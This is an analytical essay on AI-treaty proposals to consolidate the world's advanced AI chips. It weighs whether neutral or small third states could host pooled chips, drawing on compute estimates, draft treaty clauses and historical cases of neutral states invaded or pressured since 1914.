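# Placing the world's pooled AI chips in neutral or small third states

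## Pooled AI chips and the reasons for a third-state host

An AI chip, also called an AI accelerator, is a processor that trains and runs AI models by doing vast numbers of simple multiplications and additions in parallel. Some proposed AI treaties would move the world's advanced chips into a few declared facilities that inspectors could monitor, a step called consolidation. Whoever controls the territory where a facility stands might seize the chips. The obvious locations are the United States and China, which have most of the chips and whose AI work a treaty would mainly limit. The alternative is a third state, a neutral or simply small country that would host chips belonging to others. States have long stored other countries' gold and hosted their air bases, and that record is some of the best evidence available on whether a host would keep its word.

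### Why chips are the thing to count

AI development also needs data, algorithms and skilled people, but these are hard to confine to one site. Chips are bulky, expensive and made in very few places. TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the nonprofit institute Epoch AI. Three companies make most of the specialised memory, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that etch the finest circuits. One of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $34,000 at its release in 2022, and a frontier AI project uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

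This is why Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think a limit on AI training could be verified. The draft treaty in their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or the same total computing power in other chips, outside monitored facilities.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret data centres. Hidden data centres may be hard to find, and developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, so a list of large buildings would miss a lot. Inspectors would count the chips at each site, install cameras and check that no declared chip leaves. Concentrating the chips makes this easier, mainly because inspectors need the cooperation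 of fewer governments. Some of that concentration has already happened for commercial reasons. The 86 sites in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power.

The count would have gaps, though. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. The uncertainty in that estimate is larger than the pool calculated below. A treaty with inspectors in the factories should do better than export controls have, but its parties would still have to assume that some chips are uncounted.

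### The world stock

Chips of different types are usually counted in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments, calculates these by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100 and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is based on manufacturers' specifications and ignores differences in memory and in the links between chips, which can matter a lot. For example, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that world capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

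*Largest AI Data Center* (Cottier, 2026) estimates that world capacity was 20.2 million H100-equivalents on 31 March 2026. Quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. If the stock has kept growing 2.6-fold a year since March, it was near 39 million in early December 2026, though some of those chips will not yet have a building or a power line.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* draws on customs records to estimate how AI computing power is divided among countries. Since 2022, 72% of it has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. Applied to the March total, these shares come to roughly 14.5 million H100-equivalents in the United States, 2 million in China and 3.6 million elsewhere. An extra million H100-equivalents would therefore raise China's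 stock by half and the American stock by about 7%, so the same pool would tempt China more than the United States.

A chip's location is also separate from its ownership. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power in late 2025, and a chip's owner is often not its user. SpaceXAI owns the chips at Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, but Anthropic and the software company Cursor also use them over a network. People can therefore use a chip without moving it.

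### How big a pool would be

A pool of one million H100-equivalents, used here as a working size, would hold about a twentieth of the March 2026 stock. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, but Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips because servers, networking and cooling also need electricity. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the pool would draw 1.4 gigawatts and use about 12 terawatt-hours in a year at full load.

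Those numbers suit chips of the H100's generation. Newer Nvidia chips do more work per watt, and Chinese chips do less. Three existing sites show the range. Colossus 2 runs on Nvidia's recent B200 and B300 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). Epoch AI's satellite survey also includes its older neighbour, Colossus 1, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) covers a site in Inner Mongolia that uses Huawei's Ascend chips. The power figures for all three exclude cooling, so the table's last column adds an assumed fifth for cooling and electrical losses. A site in a cold climate would need less.

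| Site | H100-equivalents | Power for computing equipment | Per H100-equivalent | A pool of one million, with cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | 0.85 kW | 1.0 GW, 9 TWh a year |
| Colossus 1 | 276,000 | 340 MW | 1.2 kW | 1.5 GW, 13 TWh a year |
| Huawei Horinger | 81,000 | 170 MW | 2.1 kW | 2.5 GW, 22 TWh a year |

With the correction, a pool of a million new Nvidia chips would need about 1 gigawatt, or 9 terawatt-hours a year. A pool of surrendered Chinese chips would need two and a half times as much. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives the average draw of the city of San Diego as about 800 megawatts. The Nvidia pool would thus be about as large as the largest single sites now running, and at the cost of Colossus 2 its equipment and buildings would come to about $32 billion.

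Even the world's stock of AI chips in March 2026, equivalent to 20.2 million H100s, would draw roughly 20 to 28 gigawatts, and no existing site comes near that. A small host could take only part of the stock, so the treaty would have to spread the rest over many hosts or leave most of it where it is, under monitoring.

Even part of the pool would still be worth stealing. An H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second at its peak, so a million of them running at half their peak perform about 10^21. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations. Sixteen H100s, the most it would let anyone keep unmonitored, would take two years to perform that many, while a million would take 17 minutes. A million H100s could repeat the largest training run in Epoch AI's records, that of xAI's Grok 4 at roughly 5 × 10^26 operations, in about six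 days.

Real training runs lose time to breakdowns, and a thief would also need data, software, engineers and a steady power supply. Even if all this made the work ten times slower, the run would still be over in two months, leaving other governments little time to establish what has happened, agree on a response and carry it out. This danger is called breakout, which means leaving or breaking the agreement fast enough to gain a decisive lead before anyone else can react.

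### The dilemma of where to put it

If the chips stay at home, their owner's government can seize them (take physical control in violation of the agreement) whenever it chooses, because its police already guard the site. Inspectors can report a seizure but cannot stop it. Sending the chips abroad takes this option away from the owner's government and gives it to the host, or to whoever controls the host.

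The exchange is arguably worth making. A great power that wanted its chips back would first have to bully or invade another country, which takes time and is hard to hide, so its rival would get a warning that a quiet order to a domestic company would not give. Many possible hosts also have no leading AI developer, so they would have little use for the chips themselves.

The case against a small host is that a country too small to exploit a million chips is usually also too small to keep an army out, or to refuse a powerful neighbour that supplies its gas or buys its exports. The host also has a financial incentive to seize the chips. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study of the economics of siting data centres, estimates that a 100-megawatt data centre with current Nvidia chips earns nearly $200 million a month. Scaled up to the size of Colossus 2,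 that is close to $2 billion a month. A host with stolen chips would have to sell computing time at a discount to customers willing to deal with it, but even a fraction of that sum would be a lot of money for a small state.

### Four ways a site can fail

The host could seize the site with very little force, because it already controls the roads, the power supply and the visas of the foreign staff. The main deterrents are that it would get no more spare parts from the manufacturers and that the chips age fast. Epoch AI found that the median time between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it is 3.9 years.

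An outsider may occupy the site with troops, in which case the host is a victim and its good faith does not help. To use the chips, the occupier has to capture them undamaged, keep the electricity on and find technicians who will work for it, but it needs none of this if it only wants to deny the chips to a rival.

A patron is a stronger state that protects the host, pays it or can hurt it. It may get the chips by paying or threatening the host, without invading. The chips may not even move, since the patron can use them remotely once the host has sent the inspectors home or agreed to ignore what the patron is doing. This is probably the hardest failure to detect early and to punish, because the host can present its actions as an ordinary commercial contract or a dispute over inspection rights.

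Finally, someone may destroy the site or cut it off from electricity, data cables or supplies. An Iranian drone struck an Amazon data centre in the Gulf during the 2026 war, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues also report public threats by Iran's military against others. For a treaty meant to restrain AI, this looks like the mildest outcome because nobody gains working chips, but it is more serious if one side has a hidden stock, since those chips matter more once the common pool is lost. Replacement is also slow. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare ten countries and find that the typical time from a project's approval to running chips is 22 months in the fastest and 42 in the slowest.

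Measures that protect a site against one failure often expose it to another. A host with a strong army can repel invaders, but it can also refuse to give up the chips. A defence pact with a great power deters other outsiders and gives that power leverage over the host. Remote places are hard to occupy, but a single broken cable may cut them off. A site is therefore secure only against particular parties doing particular things.

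### What to ask of each case

Very few of the precedents involve AI chips, so comparing them requires asking the same questions about each. The first is who physically controlled the site, meaning whose guards stood at the door and whose officials could order them away. Legal title often belongs to someone else, and in a crisis it may count for little. The second is who could put pressure on the party in control, and whether they could do it through troops, money, energy or trade.

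The next question is what the outside guarantee did when somebody tested it. Many of the sites and countries in the precedents had one, such as a treaty of neutrality, a guarantor state's promise of defence or a team of international inspectors. A guarantee may prevent a seizure, reverse it later or only document it accurately. Reversal after some years can be good enough for gold, but it would come far too late for chips that could finish a record training run in a week.

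A country that was left alone may have had a strong guarantee, or it may have had nothing that anyone wanted badly enough to take. The two explanations lead to opposite conclusions about a host for AI chips. Unlike gold, which is worth about the same to every thief and keeps its value in a vault, a chip pool varies in value depending on who takes it, how soon they can switch it on, and above all how many chips everyone else still has. If the treaty worked as intended and left nobody else with more than a handful of unmonitored chips, the pool would be far more valuable to seize than the same machines are today.

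## Where AI treaty proposals would put the chips

The most detailed draft treaty on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task, would leave almost all chips in the countries where they already are. Another plan would have the United States and China each build in third states, chosen because the other could easily overrun them. Proposals for a joint laboratory come closest to a common pool under a trusted host. They are usually modeled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

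### Consolidation at home

Article V of Scher and colleagues' draft agreement sets out where chips may be kept, and applies to any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each government would have to find all such clusters "within their jurisdiction", move them into declared facilities and send a register of them to the treaty's inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body. Governments would update the register at least every 90 days, listing the location, type and number of the chips and the links between them. The draft suggests that sites be no more than 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights, so that inspectors can reach them quickly.

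The limit of 16 is a compromise between safety and what inspectors could hope to find. Notes to a companion draft, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It* about the dangers of superintelligence, explain the choice. Data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too, but detection becomes uncertain around 1,000 and may be quite difficult below 100. The limit would hardly affect hobbyists, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

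Consolidation in this sense would keep chips in the countries where they already are. According to the same notes, a large data centre could stay in place and in private hands, as long as its own government and the inspectors monitor it. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site, but they could keep using them over a network, as cloud customers already do. The United States and China would therefore still host more than four fifths of the world's AI computing power, and third states would host only the chips they already have.

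Article V bars governments from spreading their chips over so many sites that monitoring becomes infeasible, and it requires them to consolidate further if the Technical Body asks. This clause comes closest to creating a pool, but it applies to each country's own chips, and its purpose is to keep inspections manageable. Even an extreme use of it would put all American chips at one site and all Chinese chips at another. Either country could probably block that, because both would sit on the treaty's Executive Council, where any member can veto the Technical Body's decisions.

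A government could still send chips abroad if it gave 14 days' notice, got the Technical Body's approval and agreed on route and custody with the receiving government. Negotiators could therefore add a pool in a third state to this treaty without much redrafting, but Article V would not require anyone to contribute to it.

This arrangement leaves each government able to seize its own chips, and Scher and colleagues accept that a breakout might be quick. They write that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the treaty instead destroyed the chips and their supply chain. They would keep the chips so that people can go on using existing AI, and rely on enforcement that begins with diplomacy and sanctions and can escalate to disrupting the offender's project. Consolidation helps because a few declared sites are easier to watch and, if necessary, disable. Such enforcement seems plausible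 against a small country. Against the United States or China, it would mean sabotaging or attacking the home territory of a nuclear power, and a rival might well hesitate for longer than the training run takes.

The need for consolidation may be temporary. *If Anyone Builds It* cites an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chips with secure built-in controls that inspectors could monitor remotely. The choice of host would matter much less if these chips also shut down when they lost contact with inspectors, and if whoever held them could not remove the controls.

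Even without a treaty, long waits for power and grid connections in parts of the United States could push a meaningful share of new American AI data center capacity abroad, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*.

### Plan A: building within the rival's reach

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a year-by-year scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues present as a recommendation to governments, not a prediction. Under its proposal, called Plan A, the United States and China agree to slow AI down, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the two governments would track down about 98.5% of existing chips and move them to licensed data centres open to each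 other's auditors.

Unlike the draft agreement, Plan A lets the stock of chips keep growing fast, which makes a collapse of the deal more dangerous every year. According to *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by the research group Forethought, total computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, five times faster. At that rate, the explosion would be 25 times faster in 2033 and about 600 times faster in 2040, so one that would have taken a year would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

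In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Kokotajlo described a proposed safeguard called mutually assured compute destruction. Each side would be able to destroy the data centres that the other had built since the deal. One way to arrange this is to make each country's chips stop working unless they keep receiving a code from the other country. The other way, which he calls the "very blunt, dumb approach", is harder to fool. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would build its new ones in Canada. If the deal broke down, each country could annex the other's nearby sites. Kokotajlo presumes that the staff would destroy their own chips before the other side's troops reached them.

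Placing the chips abroad is meant to limit escalation. Many American data centres are in Northern Virginia, just outside Washington, and Kokotajlo thinks Chinese missiles landing there could easily start a world war. An attack in Mongolia would destroy the same chips with less risk of starting one.

Plan A needs a host that cannot keep the chip owner's rival out, which is the opposite of what a neutral host is usually expected to do. It relies on the rival's army across the border rather than on guards at the data centres. Mongolia, whose only neighbours are China and Russia, therefore suits American chips under Plan A, though it would be one of the worst places to put them if the aim were to keep China away. Forethought suggests also barring the owner from any military presence near its data centres or their host country, since it might otherwise fly in troops to defend them during a breakout.

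The two methods also work badly together, because China, the country that would seize the American chips, issues the codes that keep them running. If Chinese troops captured the site before the staff had wrecked it, China could continue using the chips. Preventing this would depend on a few technicians destroying billions of dollars' worth of equipment on short notice, possibly during a false alarm. An explosive charge built into the racks might be more reliable, but saboteurs could target it.

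A third great power makes the data centres harder to place. Forethought raises the case of Europe catching up. If some of Europe's data centres were near the United States and some near China, neither country could destroy all of them alone. The United States would have to trust China to destroy those near China, and China and Europe could break out of the treaty together.

### A lever that works for other purposes

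*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critique on the forum LessWrong, and the discussion under it include the objection that governments could trigger the destruction of everyone's chips for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than the American one, China might do so simply because the United States would lose more. Chinese leaders might worry that an unstable American president could use the mechanism to cripple their economy quickly and without bloodshed. Nuclear deterrence has the advantage that radar can detect a launch, whereas experts would probably disagree about whether an AI project was dangerous, which would leave plenty of room for pretexts.

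In the interview, Kokotajlo addressed the same worry that great powers might destroy chips because they dislike a tariff. He wants any power that does this to expect to lose its own data centres in return. It would then destroy chips only to prevent something it feared more, and would leave ordinary disputes to diplomacy.

That is a reasonable answer if both sides would lose about equally, but they might not. Forethought points out that under Plan A each country also keeps chips in storage, beyond its rival's reach and in proportion to what it had before the deal. In 2040 the United States would have somewhat under twice China's total computing power, but after mutual destruction it would have ten times as much. By this measure the United States would gain from triggering the destruction, while China might gain if the measure is economic dependence. Either imbalance weakens a deterrent that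 relies on hurting the country that uses it.

The high cost of destroying the chips has another drawback, which Rodriguez pressed in the interview. The scheme works only if a government would lose more by destroying them than it could gain in a trade dispute, but less than it expects to lose from a rival's runaway project. Kokotajlo expects the loss to grow as economies come to depend on AI. Governments would then be less likely to destroy the chips frivolously, but also less likely to do so when it was justified, particularly if the danger was only probable. He concedes that governments might be "too chicken" in such a case and that the rival would go ahead, but argues that the world would still have gained several years of slower and more open development. Forethought considers this the most worrying of the problems it raises, because fear of retaliation prevents an attack in nuclear deterrence,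 whereas here the same fear would prevent the punishment.

These questions matter because even the Plan A team thinks the deal could easily fail. In the comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a team member estimates around a 10% chance that a secret project reaches AI at the level of top human experts before 2040, and more like a 50% chance that the deal dissolves or badly degrades by then. The hosts would therefore have to treat the emergency as a realistic prospect within 15 years.

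Rodriguez said that if she were a Canadian citizen, she might well protest against hosting the chips. Kokotajlo replied that another country could take Canada's place, and that many would want the role for the money and influence. Mongolia, which has no AI industry, could ask for a share of the data centres and the right to see what happens inside them. The host's incentives need separate analysis, but Kokotajlo's answer is plausible while the deal holds and much less convincing if a foreign army invades.

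Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Plan A treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than sovereign states. He also expects the exposed sites to tempt governments into seizure, sabotage or hasty destruction during a false alarm. The first objection seems right, because Plan A depends on the hosts' judgment. They would have to decide correctly when to let an army in, and keep it out at all other times.

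### A CERN for AI

A joint laboratory would avoid the problem of matching hostages, because the rivals would share the same machines. A single site with staff from every member would also be easier to monitor than two national complexes. But whoever controlled the site would control all the machines, so choosing the host would probably be among the hardest parts of the negotiation.

*Blueprint for Multinational AI Development*, published in 2025, proposes a looser arrangement in which "bridge powers", meaning countries other than the United States and China, pool computing capacity to build frontier AI together. They would coordinate data centres that exist, are planned or are within reach in Europe and elsewhere. Because the chips would be spread across many members' territories, no single host could seize them all, but American and Chinese chips would stay where they are. According to the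 proposal, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in bridge powers. Even a country without a leading AI company might therefore find people able to use a seized pool, if it could persuade them to come home.

CERN's own choice of site went fairly smoothly. In October 1952 the provisional council of its founding governments chose Geneva over Copenhagen, Arnhem and a site near Paris. Geneva was central and already hosted international organisations, and Switzerland had stayed neutral in the Second World War. The canton's voters approved the laboratory in June 1953 by 16,539 votes to 7,332. CERN later expanded across the border, and most of its largest accelerator's 27-kilometre tunnel is now under France.

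That history shows that governments can agree on a host when several want the role, and that they can get local consent. It is weak evidence about the risk of seizure. CERN's convention forbids military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results, so seizing it would gain a country little beyond what was already published. The founders were twelve European states, without the United States or the Soviet Union, and nobody feared that one of them would win a war by taking the accelerator. A shared AI laboratory would have the two main rivals as members and equipment that either could use alone.

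The extension into France may be the more useful precedent. If a data centre had its chips on one side of a border and its power supply on the other, neither host could run it alone, though two small neighbours might still give in to the same great power.

### Away from cities

Some strategists would put the chips far from people. Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a doctrine from 2025, expect states to sabotage any rival AI project that threatens their security. They recommend building large data centres in remote areas, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos, so that an attack on the chips would not endanger a city. These sites need not be in a third state, so Nevada or Inner Mongolia would do as well as Mongolia.

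The notes on If Anyone Builds It take the opposite position. The companion draft deliberately omits any requirement to build away from population centres, because governments could probably shut down a data centre without much collateral damage and because many data centres are already near cities. The disagreement is mostly about how a shutdown would happen. A cooperative owner can switch off the power wherever the data centre is, and a cyberattack need not harm people nearby. But if the owner resists and the other side uses missiles, fewer people would die if the data centre were far from a city.

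However, an attack on a remote site would kill few people, which makes it easier to order, including for the unrelated reasons that worry Plan A's critics. Remote sites are also harder for inspectors to reach, and if only one road leads in, whoever seizes the site first can hold it more easily.

### What the plans ask of a host

The four approaches need very different things from the country under the data centre.

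| Approach | What the host has to do | Main open question |
|---|---|---|
| Article V of the draft by Scher and colleagues | Guard its own chips and admit inspectors | Who would act in time against the United States or China? |
| Plan A, from the AI Futures Project | Accept a great power's data centres and give way when its rival comes for them | Could the host refuse, or call on an ally? |
| A joint laboratory | Protect shared chips from every member, including itself | Who commands the guards? |
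| Remote siting at home | Nothing, as no third state is involved | Who could reach the site first? |

Kokotajlo leaves the terms with the host countries to diplomats. Those terms would have to cover what happens if a host changes government, gets an offer from a patron or wants the chips gone. Astral Codex Ten describes data centres on other countries' territory as one of the benefits those countries would get for following the rules, and calls their participation "a nice gesture" that is not strictly necessary. A country hosting a million foreign chips would have much more bargaining power than that description implies.

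## Neutral states under attack and threat since 1914

The record of neutral countries since 1914 is discouraging for plans to place pooled AI chips in them, even though they seem like natural hosts because they have already promised not to take sides. Of twenty European states that were neutral when the Second World War began, foreign armies invaded or occupied twelve, and legal status does little to explain which ones. Some of the others stayed out of the war by letting the stronger side use their territory, which would count as a failure in a chip host.

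### The law of neutrality

The basic rules are in the 1907 Hague *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers*. Countries at war may not move troops, munitions or supplies across neutral territory, recruit soldiers there or set up radio stations there to communicate with their forces. The neutral state must stop them from doing these things and detain any of their troops that take refuge on its soil. It may use force to defend its neutrality without this counting as a hostile act. Neutrality is therefore partly a duty to police one's own territory, and if a state is too weak to do that, its neighbours have a reason to do it themselves.

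The rules on trade are much looser. A neutral need not stop private exports of arms, and it may let countries at war use its telegraph cables, as long as any restrictions apply equally to both sides. By analogy, a neutral host could probably rent computing time to a country at war if it treated that country's enemy the same way. A data centre that a country at war had built on neutral soil to run its own military communications would be closer to a breach of neutrality. An AI treaty would need stricter rules, since it would be meant to limit what anyone does with the chips.

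The convention allows a country at war to requisition a neutral's railway equipment when this is absolutely necessary. The neutral may then keep and use the other country's equipment to an equal extent, with compensation on both sides. Drafters of a chip treaty would want to explicitly exclude any such right over chips.

By its terms, Hague Convention V applies only if every country in the war is a party to it. Britain signed but never ratified it, so on a strict reading it applied in neither world war. This mattered less because the convention mostly wrote down existing law, according to the commentary in Refworld's *Hague Convention (V) Respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers* (1907). The larger gap for a chip host is that the law of neutrality applies only in wartime. It does not protect against a host that takes the chips in peacetime, or against a patron that buys access to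 them.

### Belgium in 1914

Belgium had about the strongest legal protection a small state could get. A treaty of 1839 made it permanently neutral, obliging it to stay out of all wars and alliances, and Britain, France, Prussia, Austria and Russia guaranteed the arrangement.

When France and Prussia went to war in 1870, Britain did not rely on the 1839 guarantee of Belgian neutrality alone. It signed a new treaty with each country, promising that if either army violated Belgian neutrality, Britain would join the other in defending it. The London Gazette printed both the Prussian treaty, under the title *Treaty between Her Majesty and the King of Prussia*, and the French one. Britain kept the commitment narrow by declining, in the French treaty, to take part in the general operations of the war. Both treaties expired twelve months after the peace, when the guarantee returned to its 1839 terms.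 Neither army invaded Belgium.

In 1914 Germany planned to defeat France quickly by marching through Belgium, around the French border fortresses. On 2 August it gave the Belgian government twelve hours to grant free passage, and offered to pay for any damage and leave after the war. Belgium refused, as its neutrality required. German troops crossed the border on 4 August. Britain declared war the same day, rejecting Germany's request that it disregard the treaty guaranteeing Belgium's neutrality, which *Primary Documents*, a collection of First World War texts, calls the "scrap of paper". Brussels fell on 20 August. Germany held nearly all of Belgium until late 1918, stripped its factories and deported about 120,000 workers as forced labour.

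Germany, the successor of one of the guarantors, invaded Belgium despite the guarantee. German planners knew that Britain might fight, but they expected to beat France before the small British army made much difference. The guarantee helped bring in Britain, which Germany could not defeat, and Belgium regained its independence after four years.

Even this may overstate the treaty's role. Many British ministers thought that Britain could not let Germany crush France in any case, and the invasion of Belgium mainly united a divided cabinet. Britain did not go to war over Luxembourg, whose neutrality the great powers had guaranteed in 1867 and which Germany occupied on 2 August 1914. British governments had long read the 1867 guarantee as a collective promise that no guarantor had to keep alone.

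A guarantor can also use its guarantee as a pretext for invasion. Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed the independence of Cyprus in 1960, and each reserved a right to act if the others would not. Turkey cited that right when it invaded in 1974, after a coup backed by the Greek military government, and its troops are still in the north of the island.

The United States and China would be the obvious guarantors of a chip host, but also the most likely to break the guarantee. The British treaties of 1870 are a better model than the 1839 treaty because they made clear exactly whom each side would have to fight if it violated Belgian neutrality. However, they worked because Britain was strong enough to decide a war between France and Prussia, and it is hard to name a country that could do the same between the United States and China.

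### Iceland in 1940

Iceland declared itself permanently neutral in 1918. It shared a king with Denmark. It had no army, only about 150 policemen and coast guards, according to *Zajęcie i okupacja Islandii przez wojska brytyjskie 1940–1943*, a Polish history of the occupation. Germany conquered Denmark on 9 April 1940. Britain immediately offered to protect Iceland in exchange for military facilities, but the Icelandic government declined.

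On 6 May 1940 Winston Churchill, then the minister in charge of the navy, argued in the War Cabinet that more negotiation might alert the Germans and that Britain should land without notice. Four days later 746 marines, most of them partly trained recruits, arrived in Reykjavík. The British consul asked the Icelandic police to move the crowd back so that the marines could get off the ship, and they did. The marines' first targets included the telephone service, the radio station and the weather office, because Britain did not want news of the landing to reach Berlin.

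The British ambassador in Washington, Lothian, correctly explained the same day that Iceland could not have stopped even a very small German attack, so Britain had landed troops first to prevent one (*The British Ambassador (Lothian) to the Secretary of State*). The Icelandic government protested, also correctly, that Britain had "flagrantly violated" its neutrality, in a note that 70 Brigade's *Iceland Garrison October 1940* reproduces from the British archives.

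Germany does not seem to have been about to invade Iceland. Its navy drew up a plan in June 1940, after the British landing, and dropped it because German ships could not have got past the Royal Navy to supply a garrison. Britain could not have known this in May, and letting Germany take Iceland looked much worse than offending the Icelanders.

The United States was at first reluctant to protect Iceland, as the 1940 correspondence in the U.S. Department of State's *Disinclination of the United States to take Iceland under its protection* shows. By July 1941 American troops were taking over from the British, although the United States was still neutral. In a message that *U.S. occupation of Iceland* reprints, President Roosevelt promised to withdraw the American troops as soon as the emergency ended. The last of them left in 1947. American forces returned under a new treaty in 1951 and stayed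 until 2006.

Britain's occupation of Iceland was far gentler than Germany's occupation of Belgium, but even a friendly occupier would gain control of a chip pool. Britain had no quarrel with Iceland. It occupied the country because it believed that Germany might invade and that Iceland could not keep Germany out. An American or Chinese government would be in much the same position if it suspected the other of planning a move against a defenceless chip host.

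The Allies also occupied neutral territory outside Iceland. Britain and the Soviet Union invaded neutral Iran in August 1941, partly to remove German influence there. That December, Australian and Dutch troops landed in Portuguese Timor, a neutral colony, to keep Japan out. Japan invaded the colony two months later.

### Laos in 1962

Laos is a closer precedent for a chip treaty than Belgium or Iceland, because the agreement on its neutrality provided for inspectors. Communist, royalist and neutralist factions were fighting for control of the country. North Vietnam and the Soviet Union backed one side, and the United States backed another. On 23 July 1962, fourteen states, including Laos, agreed in Geneva that Laos would be neutral. Foreign troops had 75 days to leave through checkpoints, where a commission of Indian, Canadian and Polish officials would count them.

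The United States withdrew 666 military personnel through the checkpoints. The inspectors counted 40 North Vietnamese leaving, while American intelligence estimated that several thousand had stayed. North Vietnam needed eastern Laos for the Ho Chi Minh Trail, its supply route to the war in South Vietnam, and the agreement did not change that. The CIA kept officers with its allies among the Hmong, a people of the northern highlands, and soon resumed supplying them with weapons. The coalition government began to break up in 1963. American aircraft dropped more than two million tons of bombs on Laos between 1964 and 1973, and the communists took power in 1975.

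The commission could do little about any of this. Its teams often could not get into the areas they needed to inspect, and its decisions on violations had to be unanimous, so the Polish member could block a finding against North Vietnam. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has a similar weakness, because any member of its Executive Council can veto the inspectorate's decisions.

Governments that knew about the violations also had reasons to keep quiet. North Vietnam denied having troops in Laos. The United States hid its own part in the war because an open breach might have ended the agreement and with it the neutralist government that Washington had come to support. A chip treaty could decay in the same way if both rivals were secretly using the pool and neither wanted to end the deal.

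### The neutrals of 1939

The table covers the European states that were neutral in September 1939. It leaves out the Soviet Union, the microstates, and Italy and Hungary, which called themselves non-belligerent and leaned towards Germany.

| Outcome | States |
|---|---|
| Germany or Italy invaded | Belgium, Denmark, Greece, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Norway, Yugoslavia |
| The Soviet Union invaded or annexed | Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania |
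| Britain occupied the country to keep Germany out | Iceland |
| Joined Germany's alliance under pressure | Bulgaria, Romania |
| Spared | Ireland, Portugal, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, Turkey |

Finland belongs in the second row only with a qualification, because it lost about a tenth of its territory in the winter of 1939–40 but kept its independence.

Sweden compromised its neutrality to survive the Second World War. In May 1940 its prime minister, Per Albin Hansson, declared that the country would defend its neutrality by all available means. By July, with Norway defeated and German forces nearby on several sides, his government had agreed to let German soldiers and supplies travel by rail between Norway and Germany. The soldiers were officially going on leave or returning from it, and they made about two million journeys over the next three years. In June 1941 Sweden also let a German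 division of about 15,000 men cross its territory from Norway to Finland to join the attack on the Soviet Union.

The law of neutrality allowed Sweden to keep selling iron ore to Germany, but not to let German troops cross its territory. Sweden let them cross anyway until August 1943, when Germany was losing the war. It then began to favor the Allies, training thousands of Norwegian exiles as soldiers while calling them police.

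Most historians treat these concessions as an understandable choice by a small country in great danger. If a chip host made similar concessions, the result would be what the treaty was meant to prevent. Instead of letting troop trains through, the host could give its patron's engineers a login, which is easier to grant and much harder for anyone else to detect. The host could keep its territory and government through a crisis but still have let one side train whatever it wanted.

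### Statistics on buffer states

Political scientists have studied the survival of states in general more than that of neutrals. *State Death in the International System* (Fazal 2004) used event-history analysis, which estimates how factors change the risk of an event over time. In this literature, a state "dies" when it formally loses control over its foreign policy (Valeriano and Van Benthuysen 2012, *When States Die*), so it can die through long occupation as well as annexation.

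Fazal found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than other states. Each rival may prefer an independent buffer to a war over it, but neither can credibly promise to leave it alone, so each has a reason to take it first. Fazal also found that violent state death nearly stopped after 1945 and that a state's power had little to do with its survival.

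Anonymous study notes on the article, Knowt's *State Death in the International System*, give the size of these effects, but the figures are second-hand and best treated as approximate. Fifty of 202 states died after 1816, 35 of them violently. A buffer state's risk of violent death was about 2.4 times that of other states, and the risk for all states after 1945 was about 6% of its earlier level. If the two effects multiply, a buffer state since 1945 has faced about a seventh of the risk that a non-buffer state faced before then. Alliances made no clear difference, which is mildly encouraging for neutrals because they do without them. However, states in danger may be more likely to seek allies, which would hide any protection that allies give.

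Later research supports the finding on buffers. Lemke (2025), in *How States Die*, extended the question to groups that hold territory without foreign recognition, such as the government of Somaliland, using data going back to 1810. The chapter *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025) tests a rival account, in which territorial disputes both turn states into buffers and cause their deaths. It finds strong evidence that being a buffer is dangerous and none for the rival account. Buffers also lose a larger share of their wars than other states do.

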